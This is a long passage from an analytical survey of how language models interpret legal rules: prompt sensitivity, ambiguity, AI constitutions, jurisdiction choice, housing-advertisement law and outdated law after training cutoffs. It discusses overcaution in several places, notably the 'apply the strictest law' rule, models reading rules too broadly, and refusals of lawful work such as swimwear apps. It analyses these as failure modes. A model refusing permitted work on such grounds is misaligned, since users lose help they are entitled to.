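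Across 15 models and 138 scenarios, a model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, changing the statement from "John is covered" to "John is not covered" moved the share of claims it accepted by 44 percentage points. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the shift was 46 points. Three smaller models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

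GPT-4, the strongest model, was more consistent than it appears from these figures. It gave the same answer to all nine wordings on only five scenarios, but to at least seven of the nine on 125. The wordings that caused the most trouble included "do you disagree" followed by a negative statement, which confuses people too. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time.

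GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities on the plain question accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered (R² = 0.60). Purushothama and colleagues used the human answers to find the best possible cut-off for these probabilities. With that cut-off, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, while always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. In one scenario it got wrong, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, which leaked through the floor when the tub cracked. Her policy covered water damage from an "internal source" such as a burst pipe. GPT-4 gave a high probability that the claim was covered, but only 17% of people thought it was.

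Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues report that Eric Martínez found almost the same figure for GPT-4 on questions from real American cases where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concluded that the model tracked ordinary opinion at least as well as the courts did. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should not trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Both can be right, because a model may predict public opinion better than a judge does and still be a poor authority in any one case.

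### Models as judges of ambiguity

*Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) reports that law professor Jonathan Choi asked eight models the same questions about ordinary meaning and found almost no agreement among them, with an agreement score of 0.051. The score for 1,007 people was higher, at 0.285, but still hardly a consensus. Choi also gave GPT-4o more than 2,000 rewordings of the same legal question. Depending on the wording, the model could be completely confident in either of two opposite answers.

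Scher used a similar method on eight cases from the federal appeals court for the western states, with 100 rewordings of each question. Scher recorded the probabilities GPT-4 Turbo assigned to different confidence scores between 0 and 100, instead of reading its answers. Scher treated an average score near the middle of the range as a finding that the text was ambiguous. On that measure, GPT-4 Turbo matched the court's majority in four of the eight cases.

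One of the four matches was probably accidental. Amazon workers in Oregon wanted pay for the time they spent in security queues, and the court found the statute ambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so their average of 66 does not show consistent doubt. The model was often certain, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

Some of the mismatches are weak evidence of how well the model understands language. In an extradition case, the court decided that the phrase "charged with" was clear after comparing it with the rest of the treaty and with similar treaties. Scher's prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo only the phrase, which a person might well have found ambiguous without that context.

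Newer models are less sensitive to rewording. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and others, who collected new human answers to similar insurance questions and tested GPT-5, released in 2025. Rewording had relatively little effect on GPT-5's answers when its reasoning mode was on, but they still did not match people's answers well. Rewording also still affects many models on tasks outside the law. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as judges of other text, and almost all of them gave less consistent judgments when the prompt was reworded than when the identical prompt was repeated.

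### Recovering a missing contract term

Critics of these methods also doubt that anyone could tell whether a model's interpretation was right. Stein et al. (2026) distinguish a reliability gap (whether the results are consistent) from an epistemic gap (whether the methods measure meaning at all). More stable models can close the reliability gap but not the epistemic gap.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) used a test with known answers. They took real contracts, removed a term that the parties had negotiated, and described an event that would have triggered it. Readers then predicted what the missing term said. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, and practising lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models that saw only the rest of the contract were right 88% of the time, and different models with different prompts kept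 giving the same answer.

Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of this success to the models' general expectations about such deals and one-third to the language of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They still did better than any group of people on the unusual terms. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other parts of a contract, the models' predictions changed in the direction the new text implied.

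The experiment shows that models can infer a great deal from a legal text, although the insurance studies might suggest otherwise. It is weaker evidence about statutes, because the parties to these contracts had agreed on an answer before it was hidden. The legislators who voted for "source of income" may never have thought about vouchers, or may have chosen vague words because they could not agree. A model that predicts the usual answer will also do worst in unusual cases, which are the most likely to reach a court.

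### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate readings, bypassing the argument through which people would normally decide. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" in 2023. It used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review every book, and got a list of books without discussing what counts as a depiction.

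People settle ambiguous questions all the time, so the objection to models doing so depends on how they differ from people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point to several differences. A single model answers an enormous number of people, so the reading it usually gives spreads widely. People tend to treat its polished replies as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague. Unlike a model, a court or agency that chooses a reading has to give reasons under its own name, and others can appeal its decision.

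In one of Scher's cases, the judges disagreed about whether the phrase "function or duty" in a federal statute covered only duties that an official cannot delegate. The majority thought it plainly did, while two judges found the phrase ambiguous. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence in the majority's reading never fell below 99 in 100 rewordings. This result scores very well on accuracy and stability, but it gives no indication that the judges were divided.

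A developer can tell the model to list the possible readings. Waldon and colleagues propose something similar for judges, who could use a model to look for arguments they had overlooked and then decide for themselves. This answers much of the objection when a person makes the final decision. The Iowa librarians, for example, could have asked for the competing definitions of "depict" and chosen one before screening any books.

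A list has weaknesses too. Waldon and colleagues asked about "kinds of meanings," which implied that there was more than one, and the model gave six. One of these, emotional restraint, may be a serious reading of the sentencing rule or only a product of the question. A list also doesn't show which reading a court would prefer unless the model adds an estimate, which must then be calibrated.

The reply is weakest when the model has to act. If a landlord in California had asked for a "no Section 8" advertisement in 2009, a good answer would have explained that the law was unsettled, but the model would still have had to write the advertisement or refuse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. A developer can decide in advance how the model should choose, and make it tell the user that it has chosen a reading.

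### Borrowing canons and revising rules

Courts limit this kind of choice with canons of interpretation, and legislatures and agencies rewrite rules that cause problems. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries both approaches on AI constitutions. It focuses on a training method in which one model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and the developer trains another model on those judgments. If the judging model interprets a principle inconsistently, the other model is trained on inconsistent judgments.

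He et al. turned 56 principles from an early version of Claude's constitution into rules and asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising equality and protection against discrimination, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

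They measured disagreement by entropy. If p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, the entropy is

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. D is about 0.72 when four out of five judges agree, and about 0.97 when three out of five agree.

To imitate canons, He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions on how to read a rule. One was to read narrowly, much as a textualist would, another was to read broadly in light of the rule's purpose, and the other ten came from more specific canons. They tried each instruction on the five rules that caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. But no instruction worked for every rule, and only a few helped with one of the rules.

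By default, all five models tended to read rules broadly. If models do the same with legal terms, they will treat too many acts as illegal, just as they treated too many posts as hateful. The rules in this experiment had no statutory definitions, so the results are only suggestive of how models would read legal terms.

In the other half of the project, a small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording with each of 12 instructions. The system kept the wording with the lowest entropy and repeated the process. A second version used reinforcement learning and penalised large changes to the text. The table gives the average entropy on the 5,000 conversations before and after revision.

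| Original rule: the response must... | Revised rule: the response must... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
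| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and He and colleagues chose revisions that most of the seven thought had not substantially changed the meaning. Even so, three of the five revisions replaced a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. A strict reader could say that a bread recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe does not promote torture. Much of the improvement may therefore come from conversations that had nothing to do with the rule. Fixing those cases is useful, but it is easier than deciding a borderline case of cruelty.

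He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may not be the ones the rule's author wanted. A developer whose rule refers to the law is further limited because it can rewrite its own clause but not the statute. It can tell the model how to read the statute, but legal systems have their own canons of interpretation, and these vary. If the developer imposed one method everywhere, the model's answers would be more consistent, but some would be consistently wrong in countries whose courts use another method.

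### Detecting errors from inside the model

If a model cannot say reliably when it is in doubt, its internal activity might. Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, tested this in June 2026 on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The models had to predict whether India's Supreme Court had accepted an appeal, or whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The method works as follows:

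1. The model reads a case and gives a one-word verdict. The researchers record the numbers passing through some of its layers as it produces the first token, or piece of text, of its answer.
2. They train a small neural network, the detector, on thousands of these recordings, each marked to show whether the model's verdict was right.
3. For a new case, the detector predicts whether the verdict is right. If it predicts an error, the system either answers "not sure" or switches to the opposite verdict.

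Most detectors had an AUROC (the chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one) above 85%, where guessing would give 50%. On the Indian appeals, Llama-8B alone was right 55% of the time. With the best detector withholding doubtful verdicts, the system answered only 43% of the cases but was right in 85% of those. The detector blocked 85% of the wrong verdicts and 34% of the right ones. When the system reversed doubtful verdicts instead, it answered every case and was right 75% of the time.

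The three models started with low accuracy, between 54% and 61%. Always answering "violation" would have scored higher, because about 66% of the European test cases were violations. Unlike the models, the detector had learned from thousands of decided cases. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a detector that knows the model is wrong also knows the right answer. Some of the improvement may come from learning how these courts usually decide, rather than from detecting doubt inside the model.

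The method needs access to a model's internal activity, which developers have but outside users of closed models do not. It also needs cases with known outcomes. A detector trained on past judgments may learn to recognise when a model is about to contradict the courts. But because every case in that training data is labelled either right or wrong, the detector cannot learn from it to recognise cases on which informed judges would split evenly.

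### What "clearly illegal" adds

A developer can avoid many of these questions by telling the model to refuse only what is "clearly illegal". The rule then covers only cases in Hart's core. Under a test such as the German formula for incitement to hatred, a post would be clearly criminal only if it clearly met every condition, so the rule would not cover the contested "German potatoes" post.

Suppose a model receives 100 requests and correctly gives each a 60% chance of being illegal. If it refuses any request that is more likely illegal than not, it refuses all 100, and about 40 of those refusals are mistakes. If it refuses only "clearly" illegal requests, and "clearly" means at least a 90% chance, it helps with all 100, about 60 of which are illegal. The better threshold depends on how much harm the illegal requests would do, which the word "clearly" doesn't indicate.

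The qualifier "clearly" also leaves open whether the facts or the law must be clear. xAI's instruction about users who are "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity" is mostly about facts, such as what the user intends. But a request can be clear about the facts and still raise an unsettled question of law, as the landlord's would have in 2009. If a specification is meant to require clarity about both, it should state that explicitly.

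It also does not settle who decides what is clear. Scher cites Justice Brett Kavanaugh's observation that judges have different thresholds for calling a statute unambiguous. Someone who reads the park rule literally will think it clearly bans the war memorial, while someone who considers its purpose may think it clearly does not. A model's confidence is a poor test of clarity, since GPT-4 Turbo was very sure about a point that divided the judges. "Clearly" is itself open-textured, because some cases are neither plainly clear nor plainly doubtful.

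Legislatures that use such qualifiers often add a rule for the remaining cases. Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which the EU's Digital Services Act has since largely replaced, large platforms had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, but generally had seven days for other unlawful posts so that they had time to investigate. A specification could similarly have the model refuse clear violations and, in doubtful cases, explain the doubt and decide based on the likely harm.

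## Whose law applies

When a German statute orders platforms to remove unlawful posts, German courts read "unlawful" as unlawful in Germany, because that is the legislature's territory. A company's specification has no territory and may refer to "illegal discrimination" without naming a place, even though a single request can have links to several countries.

Suppose a woman in Berlin uses a writing app from a company in Toronto. The app runs on a server in Ireland and uses a model from a developer in San Francisco. She asks for a post accusing a restaurant owner in São Paulo of cheating his staff. Under the specification, the model must not help with unlawful defamation, but the post may be lawful in one of these five places and unlawful in another.

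Courts have rules for such cases, called conflict of laws, that vary by subject. The law of the place where the building stands usually governs housing, and the law of the place where the harm occurred often governs an injury. The parties to a contract can usually choose which law applies. The same user may therefore need German law for one question and Brazilian law for the next.

### What a model can know about the place

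*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the places whose law a developer could have its system follow. They include the locations of the servers, the developer, the deployer (the business that offers the model in a product), the user, and the people affected by the system's actions. A model has very different amounts of information about each of these locations.

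| Place | What the model usually knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The servers | Nothing | The company can move the work to another country to save money |
| The developer | The country, from training | Every user gets the same country's law |
| The deployer | Whatever the system prompt includes | Many businesses sell in several countries |
| The user | What the user writes, and any location the product passes on | Users travel, and some hide their location |
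| The people affected | Only what the request mentions | They may be strangers to the user, or live in many countries |

The developer's country is the only place a model can nearly always identify, but that country's law seldom determines whether a user in another country may do something. The location of the people affected often matters most, and the model may have no information about it.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could work out whose law applies from live location data, information about the user or deployer, and legal agreements that name a jurisdiction. Each of these sources has limits. Location data shows where the user is, which doesn't help if the flat they want to let is in another city. An agreement may state that Californian law governs disputes between the company and its customers, but a customer in Berlin who incites hatred has still broken German law.

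Kolt and colleagues also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose which law applies. If the user's word determined which law applied, anyone who wanted an illegal post could claim to live somewhere it was legal. A developer can decide only which law its model will try to follow, because courts will apply their own rules to the user regardless of the specification.

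### Two advertisements in Brooklyn

The legal answer can be in doubt even when a request names the place. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) gives two examples in which a user wants a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active". If the user adds "No white people", the model should write the ad without those words and explain that a racial exclusion would be discriminatory. If the user adds "No parents", the model should include the exclusion, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation.

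OpenAI put the first example under its root-level rule against hateful content about protected groups, and the second under a rule against gratuitous abuse, a rule that users can override. Neither is under the rule on applicable laws, and the sample answer describes the racial exclusion as discriminatory but not as illegal. So the examples illustrate OpenAI's own policy rather than its reading of housing law. But a model that must also avoid helping people break the law has to determine whether the advertisements are legal, which in Brooklyn depends on federal, state and city law.

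The federal Fair Housing Act, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, bars anyone from making, printing or publishing an advertisement for the rental of a dwelling that indicates a preference or limitation based on race, colour, religion, sex, handicap, familial status or national origin. "No white people" is a limitation based on race, and the rule does not protect only minorities.

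Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, familial status means that someone under 18 lives with a parent, a legal custodian or a person whom either of them has designated in writing. The protection also covers anyone who is pregnant or in the process of getting custody of a child. "No parents" is slightly wider, since it also excludes a father whose children have grown up and left home. But it excludes every parent who has a young child at home, so the advertising rule, taken alone, appears to forbid both advertisements.

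The Act exempts some small owners from its other rules on renting, but not from its rule on advertising. Under the Act, a woman who lives in one flat of her own three-flat house may refuse to let another to a family, but she may not write "no parents" in the notice. A model that applied the exemption without this limit would wrongly allow the notice.

However, the Act applies only to advertisements for a "dwelling", and a person seeking a roommate is offering part of one. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered whether the Act covers such offers in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.Com, LLC* (2012). Fair housing groups had sued a website that let people state preferences about a roommate's sex, sexual orientation and children. Judge Alex Kozinski asked whether a dwelling could be "a bottom bunk and half an armoire". He concluded that the word means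 an independent living unit, so the Act does not cover the choice of a roommate within one. Applying it to roommates would also have raised a constitutional problem, because people have a right to choose whom they live with.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, the Act covers neither Brooklyn advertisement. The decision doesn't bind courts in New York, which is in a different federal circuit, though they may find it persuasive. A model that presented the decision as settled law in Brooklyn would show jurisdictional drift within a single country.

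The ruling's scope is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Roommate-finder doesn't facilitate discrimination, court rules* reports that a lawyer for the fair housing groups asked what the ruling meant for boarding houses, where tenants share a living room and bathroom. The Ninth Circuit also held that California's housing law does not cover sharing living units, but a federal court's reading of a state statute doesn't bind that state's courts.

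The Fair Housing Act treats the two advertisements alike. Both are illegal if a share of a flat is a dwelling, and otherwise the Act covers neither. The federal statute that distinguishes them is the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which forbids racial discrimination in letting property but has no rule about parents. It doesn't cover advertising, so it matters only when the user turns someone away, and a court might hold that it doesn't apply to roommates.

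New York State also protects familial status. But its housing rules do not apply when the occupant of a house or apartment rents out a room, according to a summary by Yeshiva University. Essex County, New York's *Basic Guide to Fair Housing* describes the exception more narrowly, as one for "owner-occupied" room-shares. The difference matters in Brooklyn, where many people looking for a roommate are tenants. The statute appears to exempt both tenants and resident owners, in their advertisements as well as their choice of roommate.

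City law is the least certain part of the answer. New York City's *What Are the Protected Classes?* says the city's Human Rights Law protects more classes than federal or state law does. The city also appears to exempt an occupant who rents out a room, except in publicly assisted housing. If so, a tenant in publicly assisted housing could break city law with an advertisement that would be legal for a tenant in other housing.

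The table gives the likely result for someone who shares their own flat and for a landlord who lives elsewhere and lets a whole flat. The result in each cell applies to both advertisements.

| Law | Tenant looking for a roommate | Landlord letting a whole flat |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Unsettled in New York | Illegal |
| New York State | Probably legal | Illegal |
| New York City | Probably legal, except in publicly assisted housing | Illegal |

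OpenAI's two answers are still defensible. A company may refuse to write a racial exclusion that the law allows, and a tenant who writes "no parents" is probably within the law. But a model could wrongly learn from the second example that parents are not a protected group in housing. It would then write the same words for a landlord, who may not use them anywhere in the United States except for certain housing for older people.

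Landlords make this mistake often. In an Iowa Civil Rights Commission study of housing advertisements, 90% of the potentially discriminatory ones concerned familial status. Many asked for "students" or "professionals", which parents could take to mean that families were unwelcome. A model would be more likely to miss the legal issue in those words than in "no parents".

The law in London would be closer to OpenAI's distinction. The Equality Act lists race but not parenthood among its nine protected characteristics, and its exceptions for people who share their own home do not cover race. An example that fits one country's law can therefore mislead a model about another country's law, even when the example names a city in the second country.

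The two advertisement examples may have been changed or removed since October 2025. OpenAI did not mention them in its release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, but both revisions included small edits that it did not describe there.

### Evidence of jurisdictional drift

To measure jurisdictional drift, a researcher has to ask questions whose correct answers differ by jurisdiction and record which jurisdiction's law each wrong answer matches. Tests that compare jurisdictions usually ask such questions but don't record which law the wrong answers match.

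LaborBench, from researchers at Stanford University, compares American states' unemployment insurance rules. Each state runs its own program within a federal framework, and lawyers at the US Department of Labor publish an annual comparison. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into questions. Many are identical except for the name of the state, such as whether claimants can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits. The paper describes another 1,272 questions based on 20 tables, most of them about whether a state's statutes expressly address a subject.

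Hariri and Ho also collected the statutes of all 50 states. These collections vary greatly in length. Illinois's has about 4,700 sections, while California's has nearly 160,000. A model or search tool may therefore have to get through far more text to answer the same question for one state than for another.

Leading models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, all had F1 scores below 70% on LaborBench, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a follow-up study. Some of these models did well on other legal tests. The LaborBench scores predate the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. The study also covers STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), a specialised system for researching statutes. Such a system can help find a state's rule, but someone still has to specify which state to search.

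These scores don't show how often the models used another state's rule. Every question named the state, so the models never had to choose one. A wrong answer might come from using another state's rule, misreading the right one, or failing to find it. Yes-or-no questions can't distinguish these errors, because a wrong "no" for Ohio may be the correct answer for 20 other states.

Questions about amounts would reveal more. Under one of the tests for the federal unemployment tax, an employer becomes liable after paying $1,500 in wages in a quarter. California's own scheme applies once an employer pays more than $100. A model that gave $1,500 as California's threshold would probably be repeating the federal rule. If it gave $300, New York's figure, it would probably have confused the two states. A researcher could count each kind of error and compare the counts with those expected from random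 mistakes.

The closest cross-country comparison is the hate-speech study by Korre and colleagues, in which experts gave different answers about the same tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. Korre and colleagues measured how far the models' predictions were from the experts' judgments, but they didn't test whether a wrong prediction for Greece would have been right for Italy.

People often suspect that models apply American law by default. This is reasonable, because American court decisions and legal commentary make up a large share of the legal writing available online in English, and a user in Nairobi may ask a question in exactly the words that someone in Chicago would use. But we can't estimate how often models make this mistake from LaborBench or from Korre and colleagues' results, because LaborBench's questions are all about American law and Korre and colleagues did not include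 the United States.

A researcher could easily design a direct test of whether a model defaults to American law. They could write versions of the same requests set in Brooklyn, London and Nairobi, plus a version that names no place, and have local lawyers supply the answers. It would be evidence of a default if the model's answers to the version without a place matched the American answers much more often than the others. The test should also include requests that have the same answer in all three places, because a model that changes its answer whenever the city changes is not following the law. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of whether systems can identify the applicable jurisdiction in practice.

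### Naming the place

The simplest remedy is to name the jurisdiction in the system prompt. A German bank that uses a model to answer customers can write that German law applies, and will usually be right. Kolt and colleagues suggest also putting rules for choosing the jurisdiction in the system prompt or in the software around the model. A housing website could use the rule "use the law of the place where the property is", which is more useful than the name of one country.

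However, the instruction can be wrong for some users or too general for others. "The user is in the United States" would not have settled whether the Sacramento landlord could write "no Section 8", because the answer depended on the state. In Brooklyn, the answer may also depend on the city and on whether the flat is publicly assisted. Giving the model the user's precise location would help with some questions, but it would reduce the user's privacy and would mislead the model when the user asks about a flat elsewhere.

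Naming the place also doesn't tell the model what the law there is. LaborBench names the state in every question, but the models still made many mistakes. Kolt and colleagues therefore pair the jurisdictional rules with regularly updated databases of each place's law, which the model could consult when it answers.

### Asking the user

A model can also ask the user for missing facts. For the Brooklyn advertisement, the most useful question is whether the user lives in the flat, since the answer separates a tenant looking for a roommate from a landlord. Asking "Where are you?" would add nothing, because the request already mentions Brooklyn. Choosing the right question requires knowing which fact the law depends on, so this remedy works best for models that already know a good deal of law.

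A model that asks too often which place's law applies will annoy users. Suppose 100 requests could each fall under the law of either of two places, and the two laws give different results in 15 of them. If the model always asks, it will bother 85 people unnecessarily. It can avoid this by asking only when the results differ, but it must first work out the answer under both laws.

Users may lie about where they are, particularly if an honest answer would lead to a refusal. Some have better reasons not to answer. For example, a gay man in a country that criminalises his relationships takes a risk by telling a company where he is. An AI agent that posts advertisements overnight may have nobody to ask until morning.

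When the user only wants advice, the model can avoid the question by giving a conditional answer. It could write the roommate advertisement and add that a landlord letting a whole flat may not use the words "no parents". This gives the user one more sentence to read. A conditional answer is less practical when ten countries might be relevant, and it doesn't help an agent that has to decide whether to post the advertisement.

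### Applying the strictest law

A cautious developer might have its model refuse anything that is illegal in any place that could be relevant. The model then doesn't need to know where the user is, and if it knows all the laws, it never helps with an act that is illegal there. But this rule also applies each country's restrictions to everyone else. In Thailand, insulting the king carries a prison sentence of up to 15 years, so a comedian in Dublin could not get help with a joke about him.

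The number of countries makes this worse. If each of 190 countries had a 1% chance of forbidding a given request, independently of the others, at least one would forbid it about 85% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.85). The true figure would be lower because neighbouring countries and former colonies often have similar laws. But a model that enforced every country's laws everywhere would still refuse many requests, even if each country prohibited few.

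Sometimes there is no strictest law to apply. An American court may order a bank to hand over records that Swiss law forbids it to disclose. A model advising the bank can't satisfy both the order and Swiss law by being careful. Strictness can also depend on the party, because a rule that restricts landlords gives tenants more freedom.

Using the developer's law everywhere also exports one country's rules, and it can make a model too permissive as well as too strict. American law protects most hateful speech, so a model that followed it in Germany would help write posts that are crimes there. OpenAI limits this problem by applying each country's law to deployments in that country, so a restriction one country requires doesn't have to affect users in another.

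The strictest-law rule adds the fewest restrictions when a developer limits it to a few places or subjects. For the post about the restaurant owner, the model could consider only German and Brazilian law, which apply where the writer and her target live, and ignore the law where the server is located. For subjects such as sexual abuse material involving real children, nearly every country forbids the central cases, so a single strict rule prohibits almost nothing that users' own laws would allow.

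## Law that changes after the model is trained

A model may identify the right country's law but apply an old version of it. Suppose a tenant in Hamburg receives notice to leave in February 2025, objects by email on grounds of hardship, and asks a model whether the objection is valid. The German Civil Code required a signed letter for such objections until 1 January 2025, when email became sufficient. A model trained on the Code as it stood in 2024 will answer that the objection is invalid. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a case like this one in *Asking For An Old Friend* to test whether models apply outdated law.

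The mistake comes from the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A reference to "applicable law" is meant to change with the law, but a model that relies on memory can supply only the law it saw in training. In practice, the dynamic reference becomes a static one, fixed at a date that nobody chose and the specification doesn't state. The date also differs between models, so two models trained on the same specification can follow different versions of German tenancy law. It is also imprecise, because the training data contains far fewer documents about a law passed a month before the cutoff than about one passed five years earlier.

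### How laws change

The tenancy rule changed by amendment, which replaces some of a law's words and leaves the rest in force. Repeal removes the whole law. Germany's repeal of its special offence of insulting a foreign head of state took effect in January 2018. A model that had learned only the older code might refuse to help with a joke about a foreign president and cite an offence that no longer exists. The joke could still be illegal under the ordinary offence of insult, which also protects presidents but has a different test.

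A legislature can also pass a law that applies only from a later date, and can then postpone that date. Until the law takes effect, its text is in the statute book but nobody has to obey it.

Courts can change what is legal even when the statutes stay the same. When the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, some states could again enforce abortion bans that they had passed before 1973. A model that looked only for recent changes to those statutes would have found none.

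Other changes are harder to classify. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) presents a test covering 880 pairs of EU legal acts. It uses seven kinds of link from the EU's official database: one act can repeal another expressly or by implication, extend its validity or its application, complete it, correct it, or make it obsolete. A repeal by implication is especially easy to miss because the later act doesn't state it.

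### The EU's AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act shows that several of these changes can happen at once. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply from different dates. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In the original text, these duties applied to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027.

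The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation also banned "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

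A model trained before July 2026 would probably give the answers in the middle column of this table. The last column gives the correct answers as of 5 December 2026.

| Question | Under the original Act | Under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do the high-risk duties apply to software that ranks job applicants? | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | No, not until 2 December 2027 |
| Do they apply to an AI safety component in a lift? | No, not until 2 August 2027 | No, not until 2 August 2028 |
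| Does the Act ban nudification apps? | No | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |

The model is too strict about recruitment software, wrongly telling a small firm that it is already breaking the law, and too permissive about nudification apps. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* points out that a company that has heard only that the EU "delayed" the Act could miss the new bans, and so could a model that has learned only that summary.

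For the lift, the model gives the right verdict but the wrong date. For recruitment software, the original timetable gives the wrong verdict from 2 August 2026 to 1 December 2027. After that, both timetables give "yes", so the error will disappear without any further change in the law.

A model trained in the spring of 2026 could also wrongly present a condition from a draft as law. Under the European Commission's November 2025 proposal, the high-risk duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and to products after twelve months, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted has fixed dates instead. But the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* called the earlier version "final", and the model could have learned from such articles.

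Applying the ban also requires knowing its details. It covers companies that offer a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such images. The part on intimate images excludes cartoonish pictures and pictures whose subjects have freely consented. Without these details, a model might wrongly refuse to help with an app for trying on swimwear. The Act's earlier lack of a ban did not make nudification legal, since the same conduct may break national criminal law.

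### Official lists

Some legal categories depend on a list that an authority can change without amending the statute. American law makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a foreign terrorist organisation, and the State Department decides which organisations are on the list. In February 2025 it added eight Latin American gangs and cartels, including the Sinaloa cartel. A model whose training data ended in December 2024 would be wrong about all eight. It could not detect the error from the statute's wording, which did not change, or from the groups' conduct, since the Sinaloa cartel was just as violent the day before it was listed.

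Regulators also keep many obscure lists, and a model may not learn of a change to one of them, even if it happened before the cutoff, because few web pages discuss it. In 2026, for example, the European Commission amended the EU's chemical restrictions to address 2,4-dinitrotoluene, an ingredient of some explosives, in "articles", the law's term for finished objects. Far fewer pages discuss a change like this than the thousands that discuss the cartel designations.

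According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus also moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the list in the AI Act's first annex. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to products under Section B. A model that relied on the old annex would therefore give a manufacturer of industrial robots the wrong rules, even if it used the new dates.

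### Measuring outdated-law errors

Prior and colleagues measured how models handle amendments they could not have learned about. They collected changes to six German statutes that took effect after 1 November 2024 and used a model to write questions whose answers depended on the change. Legal experts rejected questions that contained errors or gave the same result under the old and new versions of the statute, leaving 115 questions.

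Without access to outside texts, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions ask whether something is lawful or valid, so random guessing might have done better. ChatGPT-5.1 applied the correct version of the law in 14% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 5%, and neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 questions, while ChatGPT-5.1 answered all of them.

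The prompt may have lowered these scores, because it told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided, and this version of the test provided none. A model that followed the instruction strictly would have refused every question. Another model marked the answers, though a legal expert who checked a sample mostly agreed with its marks.

Both models are now old, and models of late 2026 probably know the 2025 tenancy rule. They will still make the same kind of mistake about amendments passed after their own cutoffs. Greater ability helps less here than with most legal tasks, because a model can't deduce what a parliament has since voted for.

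Models also have trouble with legal changes made before their training cutoff. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the history of Chinese statutes. When asked whether a given version was in force on a given date, GPT-5.4 was right 67% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 91% with it on. When it had to name the version in force itself, it scored about 60% without reasoning and 59% with it. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern. Reasoning helps with comparing dates but not with naming a version, which depends on memory. The naming scores may understate GPT-5.4's recall, because its answers often left out the label that identifies the version.

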